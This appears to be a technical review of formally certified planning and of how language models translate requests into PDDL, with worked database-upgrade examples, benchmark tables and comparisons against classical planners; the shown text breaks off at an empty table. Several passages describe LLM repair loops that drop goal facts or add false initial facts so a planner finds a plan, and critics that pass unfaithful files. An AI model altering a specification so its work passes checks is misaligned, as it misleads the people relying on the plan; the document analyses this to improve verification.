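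Wang and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, certify that a temporal planning task has no plan by translating it into *timed automata*, which are state machines with clocks. Each action becomes one automaton, and another automaton tracks the goal. A model checker, a program that explores everything the automata can do, then tries to show that they never reach the goal, and it outputs a certificate.

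The translation is complicated enough to contain mistakes, so Wang and Abdulaziz proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL. They showed that every valid plan has a matching run of the machines, so if the machines can't reach the goal, there is no plan. The machines check some numerical conditions only at the start and end of an action, so they may also allow runs that match no valid plan. The system can therefore miss an unsolvable task, but it won't report a solvable one as unsolvable. A verified program checks the certificate, so this guarantee holds even if the model checker makes a mistake.

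In a test on 397 unsolvable tasks, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory, the verified system proved 75 unsolvable. Of the five unverified methods in the comparison, the model checker nuXmv proved the most, 146, and the other four proved between 2 and 112. Most of the verified system's failures came from running out of time or memory.

AI models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend this work to numerical quantities, and Isabelle checked them as strictly as the lines people wrote.

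### Between the PDDL file and the certificate

None of these certificates covers grounding, the step that replaces the variables in an action model with specific objects. A reviewer reads the model with variables, while the planner usually works on the grounded version. If the grounding program omits an action, the planner may produce a correct proof about the wrong task. For example, if a company must back up each of its fifty databases before upgrading it, and the program omits the back-up action for one of them, the planner could prove that nobody can upgrade that database.

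Extra actions are less dangerous in a proof that no plan exists. If no action leads out of a set of states, removing an action can't create a way out, so a proof from a model with too many actions still holds for the real task.

*Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) describes a grounding program that logs every rewriting step. One type of step replaces a statement about all objects of some kind with one statement per object. An independent checker takes the original text, the grounded version and the log, and confirms that each step preserves the meaning. If the program had skipped one of the fifty databases, no rule would justify the result. Checking added a small constant multiple of the grounding time. However, the system works on a restricted form of first-order logic, so PDDL would need its own version.

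The approaches remove different programs from the list that a reviewer has to trust:

| Approach | No longer needs trust | Still needs trust |
|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues | the planner's search | certificate checker, parser, grounder |
| Dold and colleagues | the planner's search | certificate checker, parser, grounder |
| Pereira and colleagues | heuristic, search, grounder | parser, Lean and its compiler, the formal definition of PDDL |
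| Wang and Abdulaziz | model checker, translation into automata | parser, grounder, Isabelle, its code generator and the compiler |
| Van Caudenberg and colleagues | grounder (for logic, not PDDL) | the checker for the grounding log |

### Proving that a harmful state is out of reach

A reviewer can write a problem file whose goal is a harmful state that nobody should be able to reach, then run a planner on it. A proof that no plan exists is good news in this case, though it would be bad news for an administrator who wants an upgrade.

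For the database, the harmful goal is copied-out. With the original five actions, the planner finds the plan stop, back-up, copy-out, which shows the reviewer how the data could get out. If the company then removes copy-out from the actions its upgrade software may use, the planner can certify that the goal is unreachable. The certificate is the set of all states that lack copied-out. The initial state is in this set, and none of the four remaining actions adds copied-out.

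The certificate shows that no sequence of the four actions sends the data out, whereas a validator checking one plan against `(always (not (copied-out)))` can show this only for that plan. As far as this harm is concerned, the reviewer can therefore approve the set of actions once and let a planner or a language model combine them freely.

The certificate also holds for every other initial state in its inductive set, whereas a validator's approval applies to only one initial state. The set above contains half of the 64 states, so the proof still applies if the database is already stopped or a backup already exists.

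If the company has to keep copy-out, a lower bound on plan length may still help. Reaching copied-out from the initial state takes at least three actions, so a monitor that inspects the database after every second action would detect that it had been stopped and backed up before any data could leave, and could intervene.

The same technique can test the action model. No database should be both `running` and `stopped`, so a reviewer can give the planner that pair of facts as a goal. With the original table, the planner can certify that the pair is unreachable. If `start` mistakenly doesn't remove `stopped`, the planner will find the plan `stop`, `start`, which shows the reviewer the mistake.

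### Long proofs and missing actions

Wang and Abdulaziz note that for most kinds of planning, certificates of unsolvability or optimality can be exponentially longer than the task in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few researchers expect. A polynomial-time checker doesn't help much then, because its running time depends on the certificate's length. The certificates of Eriksson and colleagues can be short for large classes of tasks, as the database examples illustrate, but there is no guarantee in advance that a planner will produce a short one. If a planner stops without a plan or a certificate, it has proved nothing, and a reviewer who asked about a harmful state should treat that state as possibly reachable.

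A certificate also proves something only about the model. Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can still lead to plans that are unsafe or needlessly expensive in practice. For proofs that no plan exists, the typical modelling error is a missing action. The proof that nobody can upgrade the database without back-up is correct for the four actions listed, but a colleague might copy the files by hand to another disk. The proof that no data can leave gives little assurance if the upgrade software can also send email and the model has no action for it.

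The certificate can help a reviewer look for such omissions, since it shows what a missing action would have to do. To break the first proof, an action must make backed-up or new-version true in a state that has neither. To break the second, it must make copied-out true. The reviewer can ask the people who run the database whether anything on the server does either.

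## How do language models turn a request into a planning problem, and how often do they get it right?

Validators and certificates take the action model and the problem file as given, but someone has to write them. People usually ask for a database upgrade in a sentence or two, and researchers have been trying to get language models to turn such requests into PDDL. An early system of this kind comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*. It works in three steps:

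1. A language model writes a problem file from the request.
2. A classical planner looks for a plan, using this file and an action model that a person wrote.
3. The language model puts the plan back into words, or a robot's software carries it out.

Liu and colleagues chose this division because language models translate better than they plan, and PDDL can be treated as another language to translate into. The planner's guarantees cover only the second step. In the third step, the model might describe copy-out as "store a second copy of the backup", so a reviewer should read the plan as well as the description.

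### Three translation jobs

Suppose an administrator writes, "Please upgrade the customer database to the new version. Nightly backups are switched on." How much the language model has to write depends on what already exists.

The smallest job for a language model is to write only the goal. The correct goal is `(and (running) (new-version))`, but the user probably won't say that the database should be running afterwards, because it seems too obvious. A model might therefore write `(new-version)` alone, and the planner would return stop, back-up, upgrade, which leaves the database offline. The planner could even certify this three-step plan as optimal.

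A larger job for the model is to write the whole problem file, including the initial state. The remark about nightly backups could lead the model to list backed-up as already true. The planner would then return the plan stop, upgrade, start. If last night's backup failed, the upgrade would go ahead without a current backup.

In the largest job, the language model also writes the action model. Someone might describe the upgrade action as "installs the new version while the database is stopped", and the language model might then omit backed-up from the action's preconditions. The planner would again return stop, upgrade, start. Later upgrades that use the same action model could skip the backup too.

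A validator would accept all three plans, because it would check them against the files that the language model wrote.

### Writing the goal

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) studies the smallest translation task, as it arises in automated video game testing. An expert writes the action model once for each game, and software can read the initial state from the game itself, so the language model only has to translate the goal for each test.

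They collected 90 requests in eight domains, four from planning competitions and four modelled on video games. Employees of their company wrote the requests, and more than half came from people who had never written PDDL and couldn't see the action models. For 45 requests, no correct goal existed, for example because the action model had no fact for what the person wanted. The right response was to explain that the goal couldn't be expressed. In the table, a false positive is a goal written for one of these 45 requests, and a false negative is a refusal to translate a request that had a correct goal.

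| Model | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 | 5.5 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 | 15.8 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 | 8.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 | 4.1 s |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 | 11.5 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 | 1.6 s |

These percentages correspond to 33 mistakes in 540 answers, 18 of them false positives. In the database example, an administrator might ask for "a copy of the backup somewhere safe". No fact in the action model means this, and the closest is copied-out. If the language model used copied-out as the goal, the planner would send the backup to an outside host unless a hard constraint forbade it.

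The best model made four mistakes and the worst made seven. Each model answered each request once, so a second run could easily change the ranking. The models produced many more false positives until Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible to the prompt. Accuracy also fell when they included long problem files, so they gave the models only the action model and a list of objects. All six models date from 2025.

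*TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing goals for household tasks in a simulator with many objects. GPT-4.1 wrote the right goal facts for 96.0% of the tasks, and Qwen3-8B, a small model trained for the job, did so for 89.1%. Supplying correct goals instead raised the share of tasks completed from 80.0% to 82.0% with GPT-4.1 and from 80.2% to 84.8% with Qwen3-8B, so most failures had other causes.

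TESS also has GPT-4.1 write the action model, but as Python functions instead of PDDL. Each kind of action has one function that checks its preconditions and another that applies its effects. The agent doesn't know the full initial state, so it explores the home until it has seen every object in the goal. Trying every possible action on so many objects would take too long, so TESS considers only actions on the objects in the goal, and a language model removes any actions that look pointless. This cut the average number of search steps from 112 to 55. Because of the filtering, a failed search doesn't prove that no plan exists, and the researchers acknowledge that TESS can't recognise impossible tasks.

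### Writing the problem file

Liu and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 turns requests into planning problems, using 20 problems from each of seven competition domains. With one worked example in the prompt, their pipeline found an optimal plan for 95% of the problems about robots with grippers, 90% about stacking blocks and 85% about storing crates. It solved none of the problems about painting floor tiles. For example, GPT-4 left tiles unconnected in the initial state, so the robots couldn't reach them. Without the worked example, the pipeline solved no problems in any domain.

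A low score can reflect a slow planner rather than a bad translation. In a domain about mixing cocktails, the pipeline found an optimal plan within the time limit for only 20% of the problems. A faster planner, which doesn't guarantee optimal plans, solved all of them.

Newer models do much better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Every prompt included one worked example. Each file went through a series of checks, and the model could revise it up to twice. The researchers then compared the result with a reference file. In the table, the first figure is the share of files that passed the checks, and the second is the share that matched the reference.

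| Problems | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, from the Planetarium benchmark | 58% / 42% | 98% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Classical, from AutoPlanBench | 75% / 71% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| With durations or quantities | 73% / 7% | 97% / 13% | 100% / 22% |

In the first two rows, a file matches if it has the same meaning as the reference. The researchers had no such test for the last row, so a file matches there only if it is identical to the reference apart from the order of the facts and the names of the objects. A correct file can fail this stricter comparison because the same task can often be written in more than one way. But some of the differences were errors, such as missing starting quantities or the wrong quantity to minimise. The planner can solve a file with such errors and still return a suboptimal plan.

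The near-perfect results on classical problems also depend on clear descriptions. Much of the text was already close to PDDL, and the AutoPlanBench descriptions came from templates applied to the reference files. An administrator's email would leave more for the model to infer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are the strongest models in any of these studies, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones.

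Small models can learn the job from examples. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, built NL-PDDL-Bench, a collection of about 460,000 solvable problems in thirteen domains, with descriptions generated from templates. They trained four open models and tested them on 1,000 other problems. The last column adds up to five attempts in which the model received error reports from a validator and a planner. The table gives the share of readable files for which the planner found a plan:

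| Model | Before training | After training | With error reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

Training helped three of the models far more than error reports did. But training made GPT-OSS-20B worse, and error reports only brought it back to its starting point. Larger problems remained difficult, with the planner succeeding on about 42% of 40-object problems even after training and repair. These figures count every solvable file as a success, even if it doesn't describe the requested task.

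### Writing the action model

In *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024), GPT-4 wrote the PDDL domain and problem files from a short description. It first listed the types of object, then described the actions in words, then wrote their preconditions and effects, and finally specified the initial state and goal. The system solved 10 of 15 tasks. In two of the five failures it reported finding no plan, and in the other three it returned a plan that didn't work.

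The success rate would probably have been lower without human help. The system wrote an action model only for the easiest task in each domain and reused it for the harder ones. In two domains, the researchers added missing actions and facts by hand. Some of the action models were also wrong in ways the easy tasks didn't reveal. In a domain about changing tyres, for example, lowering the car required a jack, when it should have made the jack available again.

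The action model was also harder to write in a valid form. An automatic check found errors in 77.8% of the actions, but in the initial state or goal of only 13.3% of the tasks. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, also found many errors in GPT-4's first drafts, from an average of 11 for a simple gripper domain to 119 for changing tyres. Even after repeated corrections, the planner couldn't reach the goal in four of the five runs on the tyre domain.

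*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed stages with an agent that can create, edit and test its files in any order. The agent gets a description of the task and the names and basic parameters of the actions, but must work out the facts, preconditions and effects itself. The researchers tested it on 106 problems from four domains and counted a success only if the resulting plan worked in a simulation that the agent couldn't access while writing the files.

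With DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder succeeded on 89.6% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for an adapted version of NL2Plan using the same model. PDDLCoder succeeded on 65 of the 106 problems with Gemma 4 31b, 56 with gpt-oss-120b, and none with Llama 4 Scout, mostly because Llama's files contained syntax errors. Laule and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so the study doesn't show how well the leading proprietary models would do.

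PDDLCoder also uses a language model to convert each plan into the simulation's format. In a test on plans known to be correct, 98.1% of the converter's output worked, so some of PDDLCoder's remaining failures may come from the conversion rather than from the PDDL.

### Repair from error reports

Most of these systems return errors to the language model and ask it to revise its files. In the database example, the reports might come from four kinds of check:

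| Check | A mistake it can report |
|---|---|
| Parser | a bracket is missing |
| Comparison with the action model | the goal contains `upgraded`, which the action model doesn't declare |
| Planner | the initial state lacks `old-version`, so no plan exists |
| Validator | a step in the planner's plan can't be applied |

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a delivery problem whose file lists the package, the truck and the destination, but omits the road between two locations. The parser accepts the file, but the planner finds that the truck can't move. Given that result, the language model can add the missing road without changing the rest of the file.

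The validator adds less than one might expect because it reads the same files as the planner. In every experiment by Rosa and colleagues, it accepted every plan the planner found.

None of the four checks would report the mistakes described earlier, such as a goal without running or an upgrade action that doesn't require a backup. The files are readable and the planner finds a plan, so the loop stops. Laule and colleagues measured how much this matters by running PDDLCoder with and without some of its tools:

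| Tools | Unreadable or unsolvable | Solvable, but the plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| File editing only | 19 | 19 | 68 |
| Parser and planner reports added | 5 | 28 | 73 |
| Plan critic added | 2 | 9 | 95 |

Parser and planner reports reduced the number of unreadable or unsolvable problems by 14, but only five more plans worked, while nine more failed in the simulation. Each version ran only once, so the exact numbers could change in another run, but the results show how a repair can turn an obvious failure into one that is harder to notice.

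A repair can also make a file less faithful. Rosa and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini on 60 delivery, storage and satellite problems without giving it a worked example. Repair increased the number of accepted files from 24 to 25 but reduced the number that matched the reference from 40 to 34.

Even the advice sent to the model can encourage this. When no action can make a goal fact true, one remedy Smirnov and colleagues suggest to the model is to remove the fact from the goal if it isn't necessary. Suppose the model omitted that upgrade makes new-version true, and then removed new-version from the goal. The goal would contain only running, which is true at the start. The planner would return a plan with no steps, and the validator would accept it even though it doesn't upgrade the database.

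Sometimes the correct problem has no plan, for example because the backup disk has failed. But Rosa and colleagues' repair prompt tells the model to produce a problem that a planner can solve, so the model might add `backed-up` to the initial state. NL-PDDL-Bench can't be used to measure how often this happens, because Jiang and colleagues kept only solvable problems. A reviewer should therefore compare the first version of the files with the last.

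The plan critic in PDDLCoder is a language model that compares the plan with the original description, without seeing the PDDL. It made the most difference in a domain where a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The description doesn't mention that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another, so the agent often left this rule out. With the critic, the success rate rose from 40% to 93.3%. For the database, a critic might flag a plan that upgrades customer records without a backup.

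A critic can also be wrong. Rosa and colleagues used one to compare the request with the problem file, and they checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. Three of the 12 files it accepted did not match the request, and eight of the 12 it rejected did match it.

Plans known to be good are another source of feedback. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses them to improve an action model, along with *landmarks*, which are facts that every plan for a problem must make true at some point. An administrator could supply the four-step plan and name backed-up as a landmark. If the planner then returned stop, upgrade, start, the missing landmark would show that the action model was wrong, even though the plan was valid under that model.

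## How can a wrong translation be caught?

If a language model writes the goal of the upgrade as `(new-version)` alone, the planner returns stop, back-up, upgrade, as in the previous section. The last state, {stopped, backed-up, new-version}, contains the goal, so the validator correctly approves the plan, but the database is still offline the next morning.

A *faithful translation* is a formal problem that means what the request meant. Parsers, planners and validators can't test for this, because they read only the formal problem. A test has to compare that problem with something else, such as a trusted reference file or what the person who made the request says they meant.

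### Comparing two problem files

Researchers who measure translation usually have a reference file, but they can't just compare the text, because many different files describe the same task. In Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, the benchmark gives each generated file three grades. It is *parseable* if a program can read it, *solvable* if some plan reaches its goal, and *correct* if it means the same as the reference. For the database, the grades would work like this:

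| Goal in the generated file | Parseable | Solvable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(and (running) (new-version)` | no | no | no |
| `(and (running) (stopped))` | yes | no | no |
| `(new-version)` | yes | yes | no |
| `(and (running) (new-version) (backed-up))` | yes | yes | yes |

The first goal lacks a bracket. The last one has an extra fact but is still correct, because nobody can reach the new version without a backup. To recognise such cases, the test for correctness has three steps:

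1. Turn each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every listed fact. Lines connect each fact to the objects it mentions, and labels give the objects' order and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal.
2. Add to each goal every fact that is true in all the goal states the plan could reach.
3. Look for a way to pair the nodes of the two graphs so that all lines and labels agree.

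In the second step, the reference goal gains `backed-up`, which makes it identical to the last goal in the table. The goal `(new-version)` also gains `backed-up`, but the database can have the new version while stopped, so this goal doesn't gain `running` and the graphs differ.

Zuo and colleagues proved that the test accepts two files exactly when they describe equivalent problems, provided both use the same action model. However, they worked out an efficient second step for only three domains, which involve stacking blocks, carrying balls with grippers and painting floor tiles.

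The test also ignores object names. Suppose a company has two databases, customers and archive, both running the old version. A file that upgrades archive has the same graph as one that upgrades customers, so the test accepts either. This makes sense for a benchmark where names are arbitrary, but a company would have to require matching names too.

### The scores since 2024

In the original tests, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 27B trained for the task, reached 34.2% correct. In 2026, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites these two figures as evidence that writing the specification is the bottleneck for safe agents, although it rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as very uncertain.

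The 2024 figures are a poor guide to current models. Many of the errors came from declaring object types in domains that don't use types, which has little to do with understanding the request, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these errors. Newer models do far better. Rosa and colleagues ran about 60 Planetarium tasks without a worked example in the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini matched the reference in meaning on 27% of them, GPT-5.5 on 93% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 100%. However, a model that makes no mistakes on 60 tasks could still have a true error rate of about 5%, and the newer models may have seen Planetarium's answers in training, because the answers have been public since 2024.

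The remaining errors are hard to notice. GPT-5.5 completed 59 of these tasks, and every file passed the parser, the comparison with the action model, the planner, the validator and a language-model critic. Four of the files still differed in meaning from the reference.

### Comparing action models

Planetarium takes the action model as given. *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models write one. For each of 101 domains, the language model received a list of facts and a short explanation of each action, and had to work out the preconditions and effects.

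Hu and colleagues scored each part of the result separately with an F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the written conditions are in the reference, and how many of the reference's conditions the model wrote. Suppose the model leaves backed-up out of the preconditions of upgrade. Both conditions it wrote are right, but it wrote only two of three, so the score for that action is

F1 = 2 × 1 × ⅔ / (1 + ⅔) = 0.8

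If the other four actions are perfect, the average over all five is 0.96, even though the planner can now skip the backup. A harmless difference can lower the score just as much. For example, a model might write `(not (running))` instead of `(stopped)`, which means the same thing here.

DeepSeek-R1 had the best results of the 16 models tested, all from early 2025 or before:

| DeepSeek-R1 | First attempt | After up to three corrections |
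|---|---|---|
| Readable action models | 72.3% | 89.1% |
| F1 for preconditions | 57.6% | 65.0% |
| F1 for effects | 58.8% | 67.3% |

Because an unreadable action model scored zero, the readable first attempts must have averaged about 80% for preconditions. The corrections responded only to syntax errors. If the scores of the other action models stayed the same, those that the corrections made readable averaged only about 44%. Hu and colleagues examined errors by hand and found that the most common problem was a missing precondition or effect.

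Comparing behaviour can reveal differences that matter even when the text is nearly the same. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) describes a test that puts one generated action into the original action model and uses plans to compare the two versions. With the faulty upgrade action, the plan "stop, upgrade, start" would work in the altered version but fail in the original. The test is only approximate, because two versions may agree on every plan tried and differ on another.

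### Asking a language model

All of these comparisons need a reference, and an administrator with a new request doesn't have one. The easiest substitute is to ask a language model whether the translation is right.

In a preliminary experiment by Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote action models, then people and a language model independently checked them for errors. The language model was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. It flagged 45% of the faulty action models, and the published figures imply that it flagged about 35% of the sound ones.

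The critic that Rosa and colleagues checked by hand, which used GPT-4.1-mini, did little better, catching only four of the seven unfaithful files in their sample. In one case it missed, the request was to collect a soil sample with a rover and keep recharges to a minimum. The file included the soil sample as a goal and started the recharge counter at zero, but it left out the instruction to minimise that counter, so the planner could use any number of recharges.

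The critic's instructions may contribute to such mistakes. They tell it to accept a file that has passed the automatic checks unless it can point to a specific contradiction or omission, and not to speculate about hidden intentions. This prevents some false alarms. But a request to "upgrade the customer database to the new version" doesn't mention that the database should be running afterwards, so a critic that followed the instructions would probably accept the goal `(new-version)`. The critic in PDDLCoder would have a better chance of catching the mistake, because it reads the plan instead of the PDDL, and the plan stops the database and never restarts it.

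### Translating back into words

Most people who want an upgrade can't read PDDL, but they can check a description in ordinary language. Language models can write such descriptions. For example, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* used GPT-5 to turn PDDL files into English manuals for agents.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning tool built around this idea. GPT-4 picks out the rules in a user's request and writes each one as a logical formula, then turns the formula back into a sentence. The user ticks the sentences that are right and asks for new versions of the others. GPT-4 also writes the plan, and a model checker tests it against the ticked rules.

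Twelve people tried the tool on two of three tasks: escorting a quarrelling family through a hospital, cooking for a dinner party and planning a week. They rated the output, usefulness and satisfaction higher when they could confirm the rules. All twelve said checking the rules gave them a sense of control, and five said it helped them organise a messy request and look for missing details. When they couldn't correct the rules, five people gave up after at most two attempts because the tool had misinterpreted their requests.

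People therefore notice some wrong rules. But Lee and colleagues didn't plant any errors or count how many wrong rules people ticked, so the study is better evidence that people value the check than that it works.

One of the paper's sample formulas shows how an error could get through. The original sentence calls for playtime after the children come home from school, but the formula requires only that both events happen, in either order. If the language model still has the original sentence in its context, it may translate the formula back as "playtime comes after school", and the user will confirm it. The program that translates back should therefore be given only the formula. A fixed template is safer, because it always gives the same formula the same wording. Users also don't confirm how GPT-4 converts the plan into the model checker's language, so mistakes there can go unnoticed.

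Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. The goal `(new-version)` doesn't require the database to be running, but its English translation, "the database has the new version", is just what the administrator asked for. Describing the state at the end of the plan as well helps, because an administrator who reads "the database will be stopped" is much more likely to object.

### Comparing several translations

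A program can also get several translations of the same request and compare them. Planetarium's test works on any two problem files from its three domains if they share an action model, so neither file has to be a trusted reference.

In other domains, the program can test whether the plan for each file also works in the other. Rosa and colleagues suggest this for comparing a generated file with a reference, but it also works for two generated files. Suppose one translation has the goal `(new-version)` and another also includes `running`. The plan for the first is stop, back-up, upgrade, which doesn't reach the second goal. The four-step plan for the second reaches both goals, so the program has to test in both directions to be sure of finding the difference. It can then ask the administrator whether the database should be running afterwards.

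This method misses any mistake that all the translations share. If each of three translations had an independent 30% chance of omitting running, all three would omit it less than 3% of the time. But they aren't independent, because they all come from the same request, which doesn't mention running. Using different language models may help, although an intention that the administrator never expressed would be missing from every model's input. Repeating the request to one model with its randomness turned off, as in the experiments of Rosa and colleagues, is even less useful, because the model will mostly produce the same file again.

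### Plans that ought to fail

An expert can test a translation, like any action model, on plans with known outcomes. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) follows a 2025 paper by Lin, Grastien, Shome and Bercher in using some test plans that must work and others that must fail at a stated step.

For the database, the plan stop, upgrade, start must fail at its second step, because there is no backup. If the language model left out the rule that upgrade requires backed-up, the plan will pass, which shows that the translation is wrong. The plan will also pass if the problem file wrongly lists last night's backup as available.

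The test needs to state the step at which the plan should fail. Suppose the language model made backed-up a precondition of start instead of upgrade. The test plan would still fail, but at its third step, after it had upgraded the database without a backup. The four-step plan would still work. A test that checked only whether each plan worked would miss the error.

Catching a wrong goal requires a slightly different test. Every step of the plan "stop, back up, upgrade" can be carried out, so the expert has to specify that the plan must not reach the goal. If the validator accepts the plan, the goal is incomplete.

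Mistakes that no test plan covers still get through. A language model can write more test plans, but if it works from the same request, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. People who know the database should write at least the most important test plans. They can reuse the tests of the action model for every later upgrade, but each new kind of goal needs its own tests.

### Rules that a person confirms once

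A rule that will be reused is also worth checking carefully. VeriPlan discards its rules after each interaction, and three of the twelve participants asked for it to keep them.

A database team could confirm a rule that the database must be running at the end of every plan, which PDDL3 writes as `(at end (running))`. The team would add the rule to the action model, which the language model may not change. If the language model then wrongly writes the goal as `(new-version)`, the mistake does no harm, because the validator will reject the three-step plan and a planner that supports the rule will find the four-step plan.

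Such a rule will sometimes get in the way. If someone wants to take an old database out of service, the planner will find no plan, and a person has to decide whether to make an exception. They could instead make the rule a preference, which VeriPlan allows with sliders. One participant chose 70% for the rule that no family member may walk through the hospital unescorted. But VeriPlan is less likely to check a plan against a rule with a lower setting, and four participants said they didn't understand what the percentages did.

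Rules about the plan also can't correct a false initial state. The constraint `(sometime-before (new-version) (backed-up))` requires a backup before the upgrade, but if the language model lists `(backed-up)` as true from the start, the plan "stop, upgrade, start" satisfies the constraint without making a backup. A program that reads the initial state from the server and tests whether the backup file opens would avoid this mistake better than any check on the initial state written by the language model.

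## If language models can plan, why keep a formal checker?

LLM+P and similar systems leave the planning to a classical planner because the language models of 2023 planned badly. The strongest models now solve about as many planning problems as the best classical planners, which weakens that reason for using a separate planner. But a reviewer still has to decide whether to accept each plan, even if the model that wrote it usually plans well.

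### The case for critics, 2022 to 2024

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning problems for testing language models. The problems were small. The block-stacking ones had at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps, according to Corrêa and colleagues. Even so, the models of the time often wrote plausible plans that failed validation, especially when actions and objects had meaningless names. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* summarises the follow-up studies, which found that step-by-step reasoning helped only with prompts written narrowly for the problem. Models that criticised their own plans made them worse, but sound external verifiers improved the plans.

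Kambhampati and colleagues drew a practical conclusion in a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes plans and separate programs, called critics, check them:

1. The model proposes a plan, such as stop, upgrade, start.
2. Each critic checks it. A validator, for example, reports that upgrade needs backed-up.
3. The system adds the critics' reports to the prompt, and the model tries again.
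4. The system outputs a plan only when every critic accepts it.

A critic is *sound* if it never accepts a plan that breaks the rules it checks. With sound critics, a weak model needs more attempts, but the critics still reject every invalid plan. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of being valid, the model needs five attempts on average. If the task has no valid plan, the model keeps trying until someone stops it.

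### Frontier models against competition winners

The first half of that paper's title is no longer true of the strongest models. Corrêa and colleagues compared seven language models with three classical planners, two of which had won tracks of the 2023 planning competition. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. The largest task involved 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

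Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the result. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
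|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is small given only one attempt per task, and the results differed greatly between domains. Gemini beat all three planners in four domains and lost to all three in the other four. It solved 44 of the 45 sandwich-making tasks, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 of the 45 planetary rover tasks, where LAMA solved 34.

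The language models also used far more computing resources. The planners run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use several orders of magnitude more energy.

A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, but a language model may return one that doesn't work. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. Without a validator, someone would have had to check its plans by hand.

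### Structure and names

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its solved tasks, while GPT-5 lost 26% and DeepSeek-R1 41%.

Gemini may have relied partly on memory. In its visible reasoning, it consistently identified four of the eight domains behind the random strings, for example recognising a puzzle about pushing boxes as Sokoban, but it never identified the other four. However, its total fell by seven tasks in each group, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

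*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on the same 40 block-stacking problems with a growing share of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The model never declined to answer, and its plans were valid for 67.5% of the problems with ordinary names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced.

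Debnath and colleagues also found that structural difficulty is easy to estimate. A standard heuristic, which ignores everything that actions make false, ranked problems by the length of their shortest plan with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But simpler structural scores were a poor guide to when the model would succeed. In three domains, they sent Qwen the problems that scored as easy and sent the rest to a symbolic planner. This solved between 23% and 73% of the problems, depending on the score and the domain, although the symbolic planner alone would have solved them all. With their best score, they solved at least 99% after calibrating it on 140 trial runs of the model in each domain.

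An organisation therefore can't easily decide in advance which plans need no check. Validating every plan is simpler, and names don't affect the verdict.

### Success without the shortest plan

*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested later models than these comparisons did, using four-by-four puzzles with numbered sliding tiles. The rules were in plain words instead of PDDL. Each model made three attempts at each of 320 puzzles and had to write the shortest complete solution in one response without tools.

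| Model | Reached the goal | Used the fewest moves | Average extra moves when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
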